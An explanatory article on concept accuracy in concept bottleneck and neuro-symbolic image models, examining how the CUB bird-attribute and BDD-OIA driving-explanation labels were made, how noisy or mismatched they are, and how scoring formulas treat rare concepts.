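# Concept accuracy: measuring whether a model's concepts match human labels on birds and driving scenes

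## What is concept accuracy, and why do people measure it?

Concept accuracy measures how often the concepts predicted by a machine learning model match the labels people gave to the same images. Concepts are properties that people can name, such as "black wing" or "red traffic light". The measure applies to image models that first predict concepts and then use them to derive a final answer, such as a bird's species or whether a car may drive on. A separate measure, task accuracy, is how often the final answer is right.

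An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to an answer without any intermediate step that a person could read. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the two-step design, which addresses this problem, to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. The 2020 paper revived the design in a form that fits almost any modern network, and later work has largely kept its definitions.

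The standard test for such models is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) released it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, with labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. The counterpart for driving scenes is BDD-OIA, a set of 22,924 five-second video clips from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. For each clip, crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible and which of 21 explanations, such as "road is clear", applied.

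### From a photograph to a species

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) processes an image x, such as a photograph of a crow, in two steps. The first step uses the concept predictor g, a neural network that turns x into one number per concept, called a concept score. Koh and colleagues keep 112 of the CUB attributes, so their g(x) is a list of 112 scores, including one for "black wing", one for "yellow belly" and one for "medium size". The usual symbol for this list is ĉ, where the hat marks a prediction. Plain c stands for the human labels, each of which is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it does not.

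The label predictor, f, takes the list and returns a species, ŷ. In the CUB models, f is a single linear layer with a weight for each pair of concept and species. For each of the 200 species, it multiplies every concept's score by its weight and adds up the results, then returns the species with the highest total. The full model is ŷ = f(g(x)). It is easy to build, because Koh and colleagues just resize one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept and train those units to match the labels.

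A CBM has a "bottleneck" because f receives information about the photograph only through ĉ, so overwriting a concept score can change the predicted species. Not every model that outputs concepts has this property. The network that Xu and colleagues built for BDD-OIA predicts actions and explanations side by side from shared features, so overwriting one of its explanations would not change the action.

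Task accuracy is how accurately f(g(x)) predicts y, the true species. Concept accuracy is how accurately g(x) predicts c, averaged over the concepts. Both measures use held-out images, which play no part in training. If the model gets 106 of the crow's 112 labels right, its concept accuracy on that photograph is 94.6 per cent, whether or not f predicts the right species.

### Three ways to train the two parts

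Each example used to train a CBM consists of an image x, its concept labels c and its task label y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training on these examples.

In independent training, g learns to predict the human concept labels from images, and f learns to predict species from those same labels. At test time, f receives g's imperfect scores instead of the clean labels it was trained on. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's outputs, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make.

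Joint training fits both parts at once. For each training image it adds up two kinds of error and looks for the f and g that make the total smallest:

L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ L_Cⱼ( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

L_Y is the penalty for predicting the wrong species, and L_Cⱼ is the penalty for getting the j-th concept wrong. The positive weight λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. Because the loss sums over 112 concepts, the concept terms together have about the same weight as the single species term.

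Errors in predicting the species change g only in joint training. Koh and colleagues describe this as letting the model refine its version of the concepts, but whether that description fits depends on the model. Joint training did not reduce concept accuracy in their CUB experiments. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that adding the species error to training cut concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent in a network that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image.

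### Soft scores, hard scores and vectors

A concept score can be soft, taking any value in a range, or hard, taking only the values 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues' networks first produce a logit, a real number with no upper or lower limit, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability. A logit of 3 for "black wing" becomes about 0.95. In their sequential and joint models, f takes the logits themselves as input. A hard model instead applies a cut-off to the probability, typically 0.5, and passes on only the resulting 0 or 1.

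To compare soft scores with yes-or-no labels, one has to convert them to yes or no, so 0.51 and 0.99 both count as yes. But f uses the original scores and can predict different species for the two. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) has an example from a third dataset, PartImageNet, whose concepts are parts of objects. Hard models and an ordinary soft CBM had almost the same concept accuracy there, 98 and 99 per cent, but the hard models had a task accuracy of 9 or 10 per cent and the soft model had 71. Forty part labels are too few to tell 158 classes apart (a classifier trained on the true labels reaches about 12 per cent), so most of the soft model's advantage has to come from something in its scores that the labels do not express.

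The concept embedding model, or CEM, widens the channel on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed it for cases where the available concepts do not describe the task fully and a plain CBM therefore loses task accuracy. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function takes both and returns a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept applies. The model then mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

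ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · ĉᵢ⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. For k concepts and vectors of length m, its input is k × m numbers, compared with k in a CBM. Training is joint, with a weight on the concept errors that plays the same role as λ.

To correct a CEM, a person changes the concept probability p̂ᵢ. If the model gave "black wing" a probability of 0.1 but the wing is plainly black, the person can set it to 1, which replaces the mixture with ĉᵢ⁺ alone. But the model computes ĉᵢ⁺ from the image, so f can receive quite different vectors for two photographs with the same "black wing" probability. Concept accuracy for a CEM evaluates only the probabilities, not the vectors.

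### Fixed rules in place of a learned label predictor

Much of the work on driving scenes uses another design, the neuro-symbolic predictor. Like a CBM, it starts with a neural network that extracts concepts, but it then applies logical rules that people wrote beforehand instead of an f whose weights are learned from data. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain this design in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* using a simplified version of BDD-OIA with a single rule: the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

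Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. In the probabilistic version of the design, the probability of "stop" is the total probability of all combinations of concepts that require stopping. The car can go only if there is no red light and no pedestrian. If we treat the two concepts as independent, that combination has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" has probability 0.92.

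The larger difference from a CBM is the training data. Neuro-symbolic predictors usually learn from final labels alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network is trained only on whether "stop" was right or wrong, and the rules pass that signal back to the concepts. This procedure doesn't tie the output named "red light" to red lights, since an output that also fires for pedestrians would still give the right action under the rule.

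In a CBM, concept accuracy measures how well the model learned the concepts it was trained to predict, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor is not trained on those concepts directly. Measuring its concept accuracy requires concept labels for the test images, even if none were used in training. Where such labels exist, Marconato and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, F1 scores (which balance missed concepts against false alarms) and tables of which concepts the model confuses. Recent work follows this practice. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports separate scores for concepts and final labels, and *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports a concept F1 for a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a stop-or-go answer.

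### The argument for measuring it

Koh and colleagues argue that a model's concepts matter even when its final answers are good, because a person can correct a wrong concept. In their example, a radiologist uses a model to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. She sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is only an artefact of the image, so she sets that score to "absent" and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues call this correction an intervention. Interventions can also help explain an answer, since one can change a concept and see how the answer changes. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, with everything else fixed, may change the answer from crow to raven.

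This is meaningful only if the number labeled "size" represents size. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that the validity of interventions depends on how well the predicted concepts ĉ align with the true concepts c, and they propose estimating that alignment by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images. A model that predicted every concept correctly on every possible input would be aligned. If a model's concept accuracy is low, its predictions may not match the true concepts, and there is little reason to expect that correcting them will give sensible results.

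Concept accuracy works better for rejecting a model than for approving one. Perfect accuracy on all possible inputs would be conclusive, but a held-out set is only a sample, usually from the same collection as the training images, and it shares that collection's quirks. Koh and colleagues note in a footnote that models that learn spurious correlations can reach high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. For example, if nearly every yellow-bellied bird in a collection also had a black wing, a model could predict "yellow belly" from the wing, and held-out photographs from that collection would almost never reveal the problem.

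An experiment in the same paper suggests that a change of setting can increase concept error. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one type of place in training and a different type in testing. Average concept error was about 7 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent on the original photographs. The pasted images also differ from the originals in other ways, so the switch of backgrounds may not explain the whole gap.

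Despite the footnote, Alshami and colleagues report that most evaluations of CBMs still use only concept accuracy and task accuracy. This conflates three questions that need separate answers.

One is whether the predictions match the labels. Concept accuracy addresses this directly, although the answer can be no better than the labels.

Concept accuracy also doesn't measure whether the predictions rest on the right evidence. A concept prediction is grounded if it depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a model that derives its "curved beak" score from cues to the species as a whole. That score can repeatedly match the label without depending on the beak.

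The final decision may still not use the concepts as named. A CEM can draw on whatever else its vectors contain. Even in a plain CBM, sequential or joint training means that f learns how to use each concept score from the scores g produces. If the "curved beak" score has in practice tracked the species, f will have learned to treat it as evidence of the species. When a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the correction describes the beak, but f still treats it as evidence of the species.

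## Where do the bird attribute labels come from, and how reliable are they?

The attribute labels in CUB began as answers to 28 questions about each photograph, taken from an online tool for identifying birds. Each question covers a group of attributes, usually the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, and each possible answer counts as a separate yes-or-no attribute. Belly colour has 15 possible answers, and the 28 questions together produce CUB's 312 attributes. Wah and colleagues took their list of species from an online field guide and collected the photographs through Flickr's image search. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then filtered the photographs, which left about 60 for most species.

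Only one worker answered the attribute questions for each photograph, and Koh and colleagues note that these workers were not birding experts. By contrast, five workers marked the part keypoints, which are the positions of 15 body parts such as the beak and the tail, in every photograph, and Wah and colleagues kept the median position for each part. Wah and colleagues expected more error and subjectivity in the part and attribute labels than in the species labels.

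Workers also rated their certainty as 1 ("not visible"), 2 ("guessing"), 3 ("probably") or 4 ("definitely"). They gave one rating for a whole group of attributes, as *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) points out. A worker who answers "probably" for beak shape may be sure that the beak isn't rounded and unsure only whether it is dagger-like or pointed, but the rating doesn't show this. The dataset also doesn't record which worker gave which answers, so nobody can identify the careless workers and discount their labels.

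CUB's photographs come from Flickr, and Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, a large picture collection. Many networks, including Koh and colleagues' bird models, are first trained on ImageNet. If the two collections overlap, these networks may already have been trained on some of the test photographs, though not on their attribute labels.

### From 312 attributes to 112

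Koh and colleagues found the workers' answers too noisy to train on directly. Some of the attributes are hard to tell apart, so one worker might call a species' belly red while another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. They addressed this in two steps.

The first is a majority vote within each species. If workers marked "black wing" on more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph gets the label "black wing", and otherwise none does. These are class-level labels because they belong to the species (the class). The workers' original answers are instance-level labels, which can differ between photographs of the same species.

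Suppose we have 60 photographs of an invented species, the copper thrush. Only the males have a yellow crown, and leaves or branches hide the tail in some of the pictures. The vote might go as follows.

| Attribute | Photographs on which the worker marked it | Class-level label | Photographs where label and worker disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 41 | present | 19 |
| Striped tail | 34 | present | 26 |
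| Yellow crown | 24 | absent | 24 |
| Red belly | 27 | absent | 27 |
| Rufous belly | 25 | absent | 25 |
| Blue wing | 0 | absent | 0 |

The vote labels all 60 birds as having a striped tail, including those whose tail is not visible. It removes the yellow crown label from 24 males that clearly have a yellow crown. It also leaves the species with no label for a reddish belly, because the 52 of 60 workers who saw one split between two words for it.

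The second step removes rare attributes. Koh and colleagues keep an attribute only if, after the vote, at least 10 of the 200 species have it, which cuts the list from 312 attributes to 112. If the copper thrush had a spotted wing but only five other species did, this filter would remove "spotted wing" from the dataset. Koh and colleagues describe the discarded bird attributes only as too sparse, but they explain that they filtered their knee x-ray concepts in a similar way because the rare ones had too few positive examples to learn from and made the final predictions worse. Each bird species has about 30 training photographs, so each remaining attribute has around 300 positive examples or more. Since the count comes after the vote, the filter can also remove an attribute that is common in the photographs if workers disagreed about it.

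Koh and colleagues treat all birds of one species as having the same attributes. They consider this approximation mostly true for this dataset, but acknowledge that birds of the same species can look different because of their sex or age, or because some parts are hidden from view. They use the visibility ratings when they test interventions but not in training, so the model still learns to predict "striped tail" from a photograph in which the tail is hidden.

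Some evidence supports the vote. Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people to label two test photographs each. For each of the 28 attribute groups, people assigned probabilities to the attributes they thought plausible, which gave 4,984 answers in total. Some people's stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they were right, and hardly anyone chose the obscure colour "buff", even where it fitted. Collins and colleagues judged the species averages from the original data to be much less noisy than these new individual answers, though not definitive. About half of the photographs were ones that CBMs and CEMs had misclassified, so they were probably harder than usual.

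*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the same procedure and reports that it improves overall performance, but warns that the vote can make a model less fair in some cases. Class-level labels are still the norm, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the 112 attributes in this form.

### How well do the class-level labels fit the photographs?

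Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels for the same 112 attributes. Across all pairs of a photograph and an attribute, the class-level label matched the worker's answer about 82 per cent of the time. When they kept only the answers with the top certainty rating, about 55 per cent of the total, agreement rose to just 84 per cent. This suggests that uncertain workers were not the main cause of the mismatch.

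To judge whether 82 per cent is high, we can compare it with the accuracy of calling every attribute absent, which depends on the share of class-level labels that are "present". Neither Koh and colleagues nor Saralajew and colleagues report this share, but two of Koh and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Their CBMs made between 3 and 3.5 errors per 100 labels and had an average F1 score of 0.92. F1 equals 2T / (2T + E), where E is the number of errors and T is the number of attributes the model correctly predicted as present, so T must be between 17 and 20 per 100 labels. Adding the present attributes that the models missed gives a share of about 20 per cent. The same calculation for a weaker model in the paper, with 9 errors per 100 labels and an F1 of 0.77, also gives about 20 per cent. Calling every attribute absent would therefore match about 80 per cent of the class-level labels.

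(Koh and colleagues put the average imbalance between present and absent labels at about 1 to 9, which might suggest a share of 10 per cent. But very rare attributes pull up an average of ratios, so 10 per cent is a minimum.)

Calling every attribute absent would therefore match the class-level labels about 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as the workers' answers do. The workers' answers are still far more informative than a constant guess, because on the same estimate they marked an attribute in about two thirds of the cases where the class-level label is "present" and in about one in seven where it is "absent". This difference barely shows in raw agreement because most attributes are absent from most birds.

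In 64 to 65 per cent of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute that the class-level label lists as absent, such as the yellow crown of the male copper thrush. In the other 35 per cent or so, the species has the attribute but the worker did not mark it. Hidden parts would mainly cause this second kind of error. They matter most for wing and tail attributes and fine details of shape, which are often out of sight and have the lowest agreement. Agreement is higher for overall colour and size. Hidden parts can't easily explain the first, larger group. Those disagreements could come from real variation within a species, different words for the same colour, or mistakes by workers, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

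Saralajew and colleagues conclude from the 82 per cent that a model reporting exactly what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels only about that often. The CBMs and CEMs they trained on those labels match them about 95 per cent of the time. They argue that the models can do this only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible.

This estimate assumes that each worker described the photograph correctly, but workers make errors too. Saralajew and colleagues show a picture of a bird with only its head visible, for which the worker marked attributes of the body and tail. Where the worker is wrong and the class-level label is right, an accurate model would agree with the label. If a third of the disagreements were of this kind, the ceiling would be about 88 per cent instead of 82, still well short of 95. Nobody has measured the real proportion.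 Measuring it would require several independent answers for the same photograph, as Wah and colleagues collected for the part keypoints.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested each model on the set of labels it had not been trained on. A CBM and a CEM matched the workers' answers 81 per cent of the time when trained on class-level labels, and matched the class-level labels 84 per cent of the time when trained on the workers' answers. The network that computes each concept from a small patch of the image scored 80 and 78 per cent on the same two tests. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that both sets of labels capture the same underlying attributes.

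These scores are weaker support than they look, because always guessing "absent" would score about 80 per cent on the class-level labels and, by the same estimate, about 75 per cent on the workers' answers. The CBM and CEM trained on workers' answers scored higher on the class-level labels (84 per cent) than on new answers from workers (80 per cent). This gap may only reflect the smaller number of "present" labels after the vote, since the constant guess improves by about as much between the two sets. Random slips by workers, which a model cannot predict, would also produce a gap in this direction.

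### Adding errors on purpose

Since nobody knows the true error rate, another approach is to add a known amount of error and see how it affects the model. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) started from the class-level labels and flipped each training label, from present to absent or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They otherwise followed Koh and colleagues' set-up, mainly with independent training.

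| Share of labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

At 40 per cent noise, the model is nearly useless for naming birds, although its concept accuracy still seems fairly high. The concept alignment score, which measures how well a network's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3 to 58.4 per cent. Replacing every predicted concept with its correct value raised task accuracy to only 53.1 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for a model trained without added noise. Errors in the attribute labels caused almost all of the decline, since the results were hardly worse when Park and colleagues corrupted the species labels as well.

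The average concept accuracy stays fairly high because the losses are concentrated in a minority of concepts. In an analysis of Le Conte's sparrow, about 23 per cent of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. Park and colleagues call these concepts susceptible. At 40 per cent noise, accuracy was 39.6 per cent on susceptible concepts and 98.6 per cent on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

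Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning. A simpler explanation may be that the model had started to answer "absent" for attributes that the bird does have. That would explain an accuracy below 50 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. The proportion of susceptible concepts also fits, since roughly a fifth of the labels are "present". If so, the noise mostly destroyed the model's ability to detect the attributes a bird has, and the average stayed high because of the many attributes the bird lacks.

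Label errors affect joint training differently. With 40 per cent of the concept labels flipped, a jointly trained CBM still identified 50.1 per cent of the birds correctly, but its concept accuracy was 57.3 per cent. The species labels were intact and can directly shape the concept scores in joint training, so the scores still helped distinguish species even though they largely no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

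Independent random flips imitate human error only crudely, because a worker who confuses red with rufous repeatedly makes related mistakes. Park and colleagues therefore also tested errors confined to groups such as wing colour, and errors that spread from one attribute to the next on the list. Performance fell in much the same way, though at high noise levels concept accuracy fell slightly more than with independent flips.

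Errors that are the same for every photograph of a species seem to reduce task accuracy much less. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assign CUB's attributes to each species and found that its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8 per cent of the time. A CBM trained on those answers still reached a task accuracy of 68.5 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent with the human labels. A model can use wrong attributes to identify a species if they are consistent, so high task accuracy is poor evidence that the concept labels were right.

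### A loss function for unreliable labels

Some mislabelling would remain even if the workers made no mistakes. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that models are usually trained on random crops of each photograph. A crop can cut off the tail but keep the label "striped tail".

They propose a different penalty for concept errors, called Concept Preference Optimization (CPO). The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, treats every label as correct and pushes the model towards it. CPO is based on the weaker assumption that the dataset's label is better than a guess by the model. The model guesses by drawing "present" or "absent" at random for each concept, according to its predicted probability. Training moves the prediction towards the label only when the draw and the label differ.

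On average this makes the updates smaller. If p is the probability that the model gives to the dataset's label, the push towards that label is proportional to 1 − p under cross-entropy and to (1 − p)² under CPO. For p = 0.9, these values are 0.1 and 0.01. Penaloza and colleagues prove that label noise distorts CPO's updates less in absolute terms, which follows from their smaller size. But when a model is rightly confident that a label is wrong, p is low and CPO gives little protection. For p = 0.1, the values are 0.9 and 0.81. The method's results are therefore stronger evidence for it than the proof is.

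With no added noise, CPO raised the task accuracy of ordinary CBMs on CUB from 75.3 to 80.0 per cent and their average concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.952. (AUC is the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.) For CEMs, task accuracy barely changed and concept AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.931.

Penaloza and colleagues also made the noise more realistic by using the workers' certainty ratings. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels with the top rating, 20 per cent of those rated 3, and so on up to 40 per cent of those rated 1. CPO improved both kinds of model. The CBM's task accuracy was 79.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 under cross-entropy, and its concept AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.876. The CEM's task accuracy rose by about five points and its AUC by 0.015. All of these tests treat Koh and colleagues' 112 concept labels as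 correct, so they measure how well a model recovers the result of the vote. A model could score higher without describing the individual photographs any better.

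## What do the driving scene labels record, and how reliable are they?

A label in BDD-OIA records a reason why a car can or cannot take some action, not simply that something is in the scene. Because drivers pay little attention to parked cars or to pedestrians on the pavement, Xu and colleagues wanted labels only for "action-inducing" objects, whose changes should affect what the car does, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road. Later researchers reused the 21 explanations as concepts, which makes concept accuracy on driving scenes harder to interpret than it looks.

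### From crowded streets to 21 explanations

The clips come from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. The right action is obvious in most driving footage, so Xu and colleagues chose crowded scenes, in varied weather and at different times of day. The rule in their paper is at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, but their project page gives a looser one of more than five pedestrians or more than five vehicles. The average image shows 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100K as a whole.

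The crowdworkers, again from Mechanical Turk, marked every action they judged possible. Earlier datasets recorded only what the driver did, so they provide little information about what else the driver could have done. Among 11,236 training images with labels taken from the cars' motion sensors, only 111 show a left turn and 94 a right turn. Xu and colleagues merged turns with lane changes because the source videos contained few opportunities to turn. Their paper does not report how many workers labelled each clip or how often they agreed.

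The workers labelled five-second clips, but the models in the paper receive only the last frame of each. This gives 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. Later papers mostly keep this split and round the counts to 16,000, 2,000 and 4,500.

The published list of explanations, with the number of clips for each, is as follows.

| Action | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Move forward | traffic light is green (7,805); follow traffic (3,489); road is clear (4,838) |
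| Stop or slow down | traffic light (5,381); traffic sign (1,539); obstacle: car (233); obstacle: person (163); obstacle: rider (5,255); obstacle: others (455) |
| Turn or change lane to the left | no lane on the left (150); obstacles on the left lane (666); solid line on the left (316); on the left-turn lane (154); traffic light allows (885); front car turning left (365) |
| Turn or change lane to the right | no lane on the right (4,503); obstacles on the right lane (4,514); solid line on the right (3,660); on the right-turn lane (6,081); traffic light allows (4,022); front car turning right (2,161) |

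Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021) specify in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* that the "traffic light" listed under stopping is a red one. For each side, the first three explanations are reasons a lane change is impossible, and the last three are reasons a turn is possible.

Some of the 21 explanations are much more common than others. The most common applies to about a third of the clips, while nine apply to fewer than 1,000 clips each. The average clip has about 2.5 explanations, so a model that always predicted "absent" would match about 88 per cent of the labels. This is a good reason to report F1 scores for this dataset instead of plain accuracy.

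The problem is worse for rare concepts because the test set has few examples of them. Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne*, a repackaged copy of the dataset, lists only 23 test images labeled "on the left-turn lane" and 34 labeled "obstacle: person". With 23 images, each one a model finds or misses changes the share it finds by more than four percentage points.

### Reasons reused as concepts

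*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) and *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) both describe the 21 explanations as binary concepts. The benchmark suite turns "obstacle: person", a reason for stopping, into a concept called "person". *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) defines that concept as "there is a pedestrian crossing the street", a statement about the scene that can be true of an image without the label.

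*Right for the Right Reasons* illustrates the difference with two frames from the dataset in which pedestrians are crossing the street. In the first, they are the only reason for the car to stop, and the frame has the label "person". The second frame also has a red light, and it doesn't have the "person" label. According to the paper, the worker attributed the stop to the light. A model that correctly detected the pedestrians in both frames would be marked wrong on the second.

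The worker may not have followed the intended rule here. Xu and colleagues open their paper with a very similar scene, in which a car slows down for a red light and for pedestrians crossing, and they count both as explanations. By that standard, the second frame should have the "person" label too. But they also define the task as finding the explanation that "best justifies" the action, which a worker could easily take to mean only the main reason. If some workers marked every sufficient reason and others marked only the main one, two identical scenes could have different labels, and no model could match both.

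A second pair of frames in *Right for the Right Reasons* shows the opposite error. Both are labeled "rider" as a reason to stop. The first clearly shows a rider, but in the second the rider has already gone, and the label makes sense only in light of earlier frames. A model given only the final frame should predict "absent", which the scoring would count as a miss. To match the label, the model would have to rely on something else in the picture, such as the general look of a street where riders are common. So for frames like this one, higher concept accuracy could mean that the concept is less well grounded.

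Nobody seems to have relabelled a sample of frames for what is visible in them, so how often visible objects go unlabelled is unknown. The counts suggest that pedestrians often do. The average image shows eight of them, yet fewer than 1 per cent of clips have the label "obstacle: person". Most of those pedestrians are presumably on the pavement and were never meant to count as obstacles. A low score on this concept therefore doesn't show that a model fails to detect people.

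### Do the names match the counts?

The published counts list a car as the obstacle in 233 clips and a rider in 5,255, which is odd because the scenes were selected partly for having many vehicles. The numbers appear to be right, because the totals in Voxel51's copy are all within 14 of the published ones. But that copy lists the names in the published order, so it can't be used to check whether each number has the right name.

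A cleaned version of the dataset provides a better check on the published label counts. Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, removed duplicates and images with missing or empty labels. They kept 7,946 images for training, 1,118 for validation and 2,236 for testing, together about 49 per cent of the original set. Removing images cannot raise a count, but their table lists 2,397 images with obstacles on the left, compared with 666 in the published table for the full dataset.

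The pattern is clearer when we add up the explanations for turns and lane changes in groups of three. The last column shows the result of reassigning the published totals to different groups.

| Group of explanations | Cleaned set | Full set, as published | Full set, reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a left turn is possible | 547 | 1,404 | 1,132 |
| Why a right turn is possible | 728 | 12,264 | 1,404 |
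| Why a lane change to the left is impossible | 6,338 | 1,132 | 12,677 |
| Why a lane change to the right is impossible | 6,346 | 12,677 | 12,264 |

If the published names are right, cleaning removed 94 per cent of the reasons for right turns and multiplied the reasons against changing lane to the left by more than five. If the totals are reassigned, between 48 and 52 per cent of each group survives, almost exactly the share of images that Ling and colleagues kept. Xu and colleagues also remark that their source videos offer few opportunities to turn, which fits the reassignment but is hard to reconcile with a table in which the car is in a right-turn lane in more than a quarter of all clips.

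So the names for turns and lane changes in the published table are probably attached to the wrong numbers. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* repeats the published pairing. *Right for the Right Reasons* adds another discrepancy by swapping left and right in the explanations about turning, so its 4,303 training images "on left turn lane" correspond to the right-turn lane in the published table.

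A similar slip could explain the riders. Ling and colleagues list the obstacles before the traffic light and the traffic sign, whereas the published table has the light and the sign first. Suppose the numbers are in the order that begins with obstacles:

| Number of clips | Published name | Name if obstacles come first |
|---|---|---|
| 5,381 | traffic light | obstacle: car |
| 1,539 | traffic sign | obstacle: person |
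| 233 | obstacle: car | obstacle: rider |
| 163 | obstacle: person | obstacle: others |
| 5,255 | obstacle: rider | traffic light |
| 455 | obstacle: others | traffic sign |

The right-hand column looks much more like a city street. The cleaned set can't confirm this, because Ling and colleagues combine all four kinds of obstacle into one count of 3,076. Their counts for lights (3,648) and signs (383) are possible under either order, and neither order implies that cleaning removed similar shares of lights and signs. The question of cars and riders remains open, but someone could settle it by checking whether a few dozen of the 5,255 images show riders or red lights.

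If the order that begins with obstacles is correct, both pairs of frames in *Right for the Right Reasons* need reinterpreting. Its "rider" label has 3,703 training cases, so it must be the label with 5,255 cases overall, which may mean "traffic light". The second frame would then show a car waiting at a red light, with no missing rider to explain. The "person" label in the other pair may likewise mean "obstacle: others". The broader point about reasons doesn't depend on these examples, since it follows from how the dataset defines an explanation. Even with 1,539 cases, "obstacle: person" would apply to only 7 per cent of clips.

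Concept accuracy can't reveal this kind of mistake because it compares the model's output for a label with that label's values in the test set, without using the label's name. A model could score perfectly on "obstacles on the left lane" while detecting left-turn lanes. The name matters when a person reads the output or a neuro-symbolic predictor applies a rule to it.

### Contradictions and missing labels

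*Right for the Right Reasons* also reports images labelled with both "move forward" and "stop", which it treats as mutually exclusive. Voxel51's copy of the dataset keeps one action per image. Its total for "forward" matches the published 12,491, but its total for "stop" is 622 lower than the published one. If the conversion kept "forward" whenever an image had both labels, roughly 622 images, or nearly 3 per cent, have both. Some of these may not be errors, because the workers marked what was possible and the second action is defined as "stop or slow down", which a car with a clear road can usually do as well.

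The cleaning by Ling and colleagues suggests that missing labels and duplicates are a bigger problem, since together they account for half the dataset, though Ling and colleagues don't give separate numbers for the two. A model's score falls if it detects anything in an image with no labels, and can rise through memorising if the same image appears in both the training and test sets. The cleaned set is available on request, but most later work on concepts still uses the original split, including *Right for the Right Reasons* in 2025. Even after cleaning, Ling and colleagues attribute some of their remaining errors to complex scenes with ambiguous labels, and they call for a better labelling process.

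### How these labels differ from the bird labels

The bird attributes describe appearance, so two people who disagree about whether a crow's wing is black can in principle settle the matter by looking again. A driving explanation also involves a judgement about what is relevant, so two careful people could see the same things in a scene and still give different reasons for stopping.

Koh and colleagues took a majority vote on the bird labels within each species, which can correct a careless worker's mistakes. Driving clips have no species to group them by, so each clip keeps its own labels, including any mistakes. However, a model can't obtain the driving labels just by working out the final answer. Once a model has identified a bird's species, all 112 class-level labels follow. Predicting that a car must stop still leaves six possible reasons, and the model has to find the right one in the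 image or guess from how common each reason is.

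## How is the score calculated, and what do models score?

A model can partly guess whether a concept is present from how common it is, and how much this raises its score depends on the scoring formula. Most formulas use four counts. For one concept, such as "yellow belly", TP is the number of test images where the model correctly answers "present", TN where it correctly answers "absent", FP where it wrongly answers "present", and FN where it wrongly answers "absent". N is the total number of test images.

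| Measure | Formula for one concept | Score for always answering "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | The share of images without the concept |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 50% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 |
| AUC | (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs, where each pair has one image with the concept and one without | 0.5 |

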